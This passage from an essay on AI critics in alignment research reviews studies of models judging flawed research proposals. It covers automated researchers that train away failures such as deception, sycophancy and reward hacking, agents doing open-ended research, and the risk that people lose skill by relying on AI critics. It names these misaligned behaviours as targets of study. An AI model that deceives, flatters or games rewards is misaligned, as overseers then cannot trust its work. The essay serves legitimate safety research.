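| Reject it unless it is clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% | 28% |

With the ordinary instruction, a laboratory that ran only the approved proposals would have reduced the share of weak ones from 42 to just 37 per cent. With the harsh instruction, the share would have fallen further, but the AI critics rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or weak.

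The conference reviewers had read whole papers, including results that the models weren't shown. But when machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without the results, the models still approved 64.8 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound. A stronger reason for caution is that the models are no longer the best available. They included Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 43 per cent in the test by Ebadian and colleagues, so newer models may well approve fewer unsound proposals.

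Models can do much better when the flaw is familiar. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), researchers gave several models a published paper on gesture recognition for drone rescues. Every model noticed that the training and test data weren't independent, which can make a system look much better than it is. The test covered only one paper and one well-known mistake, although human reviewers often miss that mistake.

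All these tests use ordinary machine-learning research, so they don't show how well models would criticise an argument that a powerful AI is safe. They also require the model to judge quality, so none of them tests whether a model finds flaws unprompted.

### Fixing failures from a list

The most impressive recent results concern fixing failures. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked with Anthropic to build automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each reads earlier work, proposes a way to train a smaller model, trains it for about half an hour, checks the scores and tries again. Five work on the same failure for up to 48 hours and share their results.

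They tackled ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, if a model behaves honestly in 40 per cent of test cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined several tests for each failure and gave a method no credit unless it improved the model's score on every one. The best method for each failure closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on another test that the automated researchers had not seen.

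For seven of the failures, the best automated method beat the best idea from a group of 28 people with experience in AI safety. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

People chose the ten failures, and each run began with a briefing that described the bad behaviour to the automated researchers and named the tests for it. The researchers were therefore solving problems they had been given, while Yudkowsky's complaint is about finding problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or rare failure may have no test, which leaves the system with nothing to improve against.

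They suggest training a model to predict what will go wrong in one generation of AI models from what was known about the previous one. Researchers could check the predictions once the new generation existed. The same test would work for people. Before training a new model, a laboratory could have its staff write down the failures they expect, and later count how many occurred and note any that nobody predicted.

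Writing about an earlier automated researcher, Anthropic argued that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, finding flaws may become more valuable, because whoever designs a test has to ask how a system could pass it and still behave badly. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, reports that the measures used in three automated projects often missed the point of the alignment task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

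### Good objections, poor responses

Open research questions don't come with a test score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

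The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computers and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one question, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had made the same objection, pointing out that six failed measurements don't show that every other measurement would fail.

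The AI reviews raised many of the criticisms that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again with a better approach. Both agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

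An objection is therefore useful only if someone can tell that it matters more than the other 20 on the list. The security professionals whom Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed described this judgment as part of their mindset. AI critics could make it a larger part of a human reviewer's job, because the lists of objections will be longer.

The experiment covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents' main AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it judged them well or would have rejected any paper.

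### Flaws that every copy misses

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) expect automated alignment research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. One reason is that if people correct the mistakes they notice and train the system not to repeat them, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are worst at noticing. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes or use arguments that nobody can check, and systems with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

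Shared training also undermines estimates of remaining flaws that are based on the overlap between two critics' findings. Suppose two copies of a model each find 12 flaws in a proposal, 11 of them the same. The formula gives (12 × 12) / 11, or about 13 flaws in total, and the copies have already found 13 between them. But if both copies miss the same 20 flaws, the true total is at least 33.

A human critic may be worth keeping even if the model is much better. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds 80 of every 100 serious flaws and a person finds 30. If the person is equally likely to find any flaw, they would find about six of the 20 that the model missed. If they find only obvious flaws, they may add nothing. If they specialise in what models miss, they might find 15 of the 20, even if they find few of the others. So a laboratory with a good AI critic should care less about how many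 flaws its staff find and more about whether they find ones the AI misses.

### Does using AI weaken the unaided skill?

People who rely on a critic may get worse at finding flaws without it. Some of the most direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths.

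The researchers compared only examinations that doctors carried out without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was six percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5.

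The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience, is worth reading alongside this study.

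Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the system was off, because they had got used to waiting for it to point something out. Reduced attention would probably be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would still lead to missed adenomas.

Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, while criticising an alignment proposal can take days. The Polish figures are therefore weak evidence of how much skill an alignment researcher would lose. But the way people use AI critics gives some reason to expect a loss. When McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers a list of CriticGPT's comments, the reviewers often kept or deleted comments but less often added their own, so they mostly practised recognising flaws rather than finding them.

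### Practising against a model

The same technology could give people more practice at finding flaws themselves. Good exercises are scarce because somebody has to write a plausible proposal with a flaw that the trainee hasn't seen. The tampering method of Ebadian and colleagues produces many such proposals, along with a description of each flaw. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 pairs of papers and planted errors built with language models, could provide similar practice on full papers.

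A workshop could use such material like this:

1. Give each trainee one design, without saying whether it is the original or the altered version.
2. Have them write down any serious flaw they find and how sure they are.
3. Show them the model's criticism of the same design, and have them mark which objections they believe.
4. Reveal the planted flaw, if there is one.

Trainees would learn within an hour whether they were right. The unaltered designs would show who objects to everything. The third step comes after trainees have tried for themselves, and gives them practice at rejecting invented flaws. Someone should check the answers before the exercises are used. If about 14 per cent of the pairs are invalid, as Ebadian and colleagues estimate, a trainee who does 20 unchecked exercises would meet about three with a doubtful answer.

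A trainee could also play the builder–breaker game with a model as the builder. The model could repair its proposal indefinitely, so the game needs a stopping rule. If the model keeps revising until the trainee runs out of objections, this selects for a proposal whose flaws that trainee can't see. An experienced breaker should then attack the final version and show the trainee what they missed.

A randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for the builder–breaker game could show whether an AI critic helps people learn to find flaws. One group of volunteers would practise alone, a second would read the critic's objections before looking for flaws, and a third would look first and then compare. All three would be tested later without AI, whereas Saunders and McAleese measured what people found with the critic's help. If the people who read the objections first did worse than those who practised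 alone, they would have been relying on the critic instead of learning the skill. The researchers should then repeat the test with the critic available, since a laboratory might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if people and models together found more of the serious flaws.
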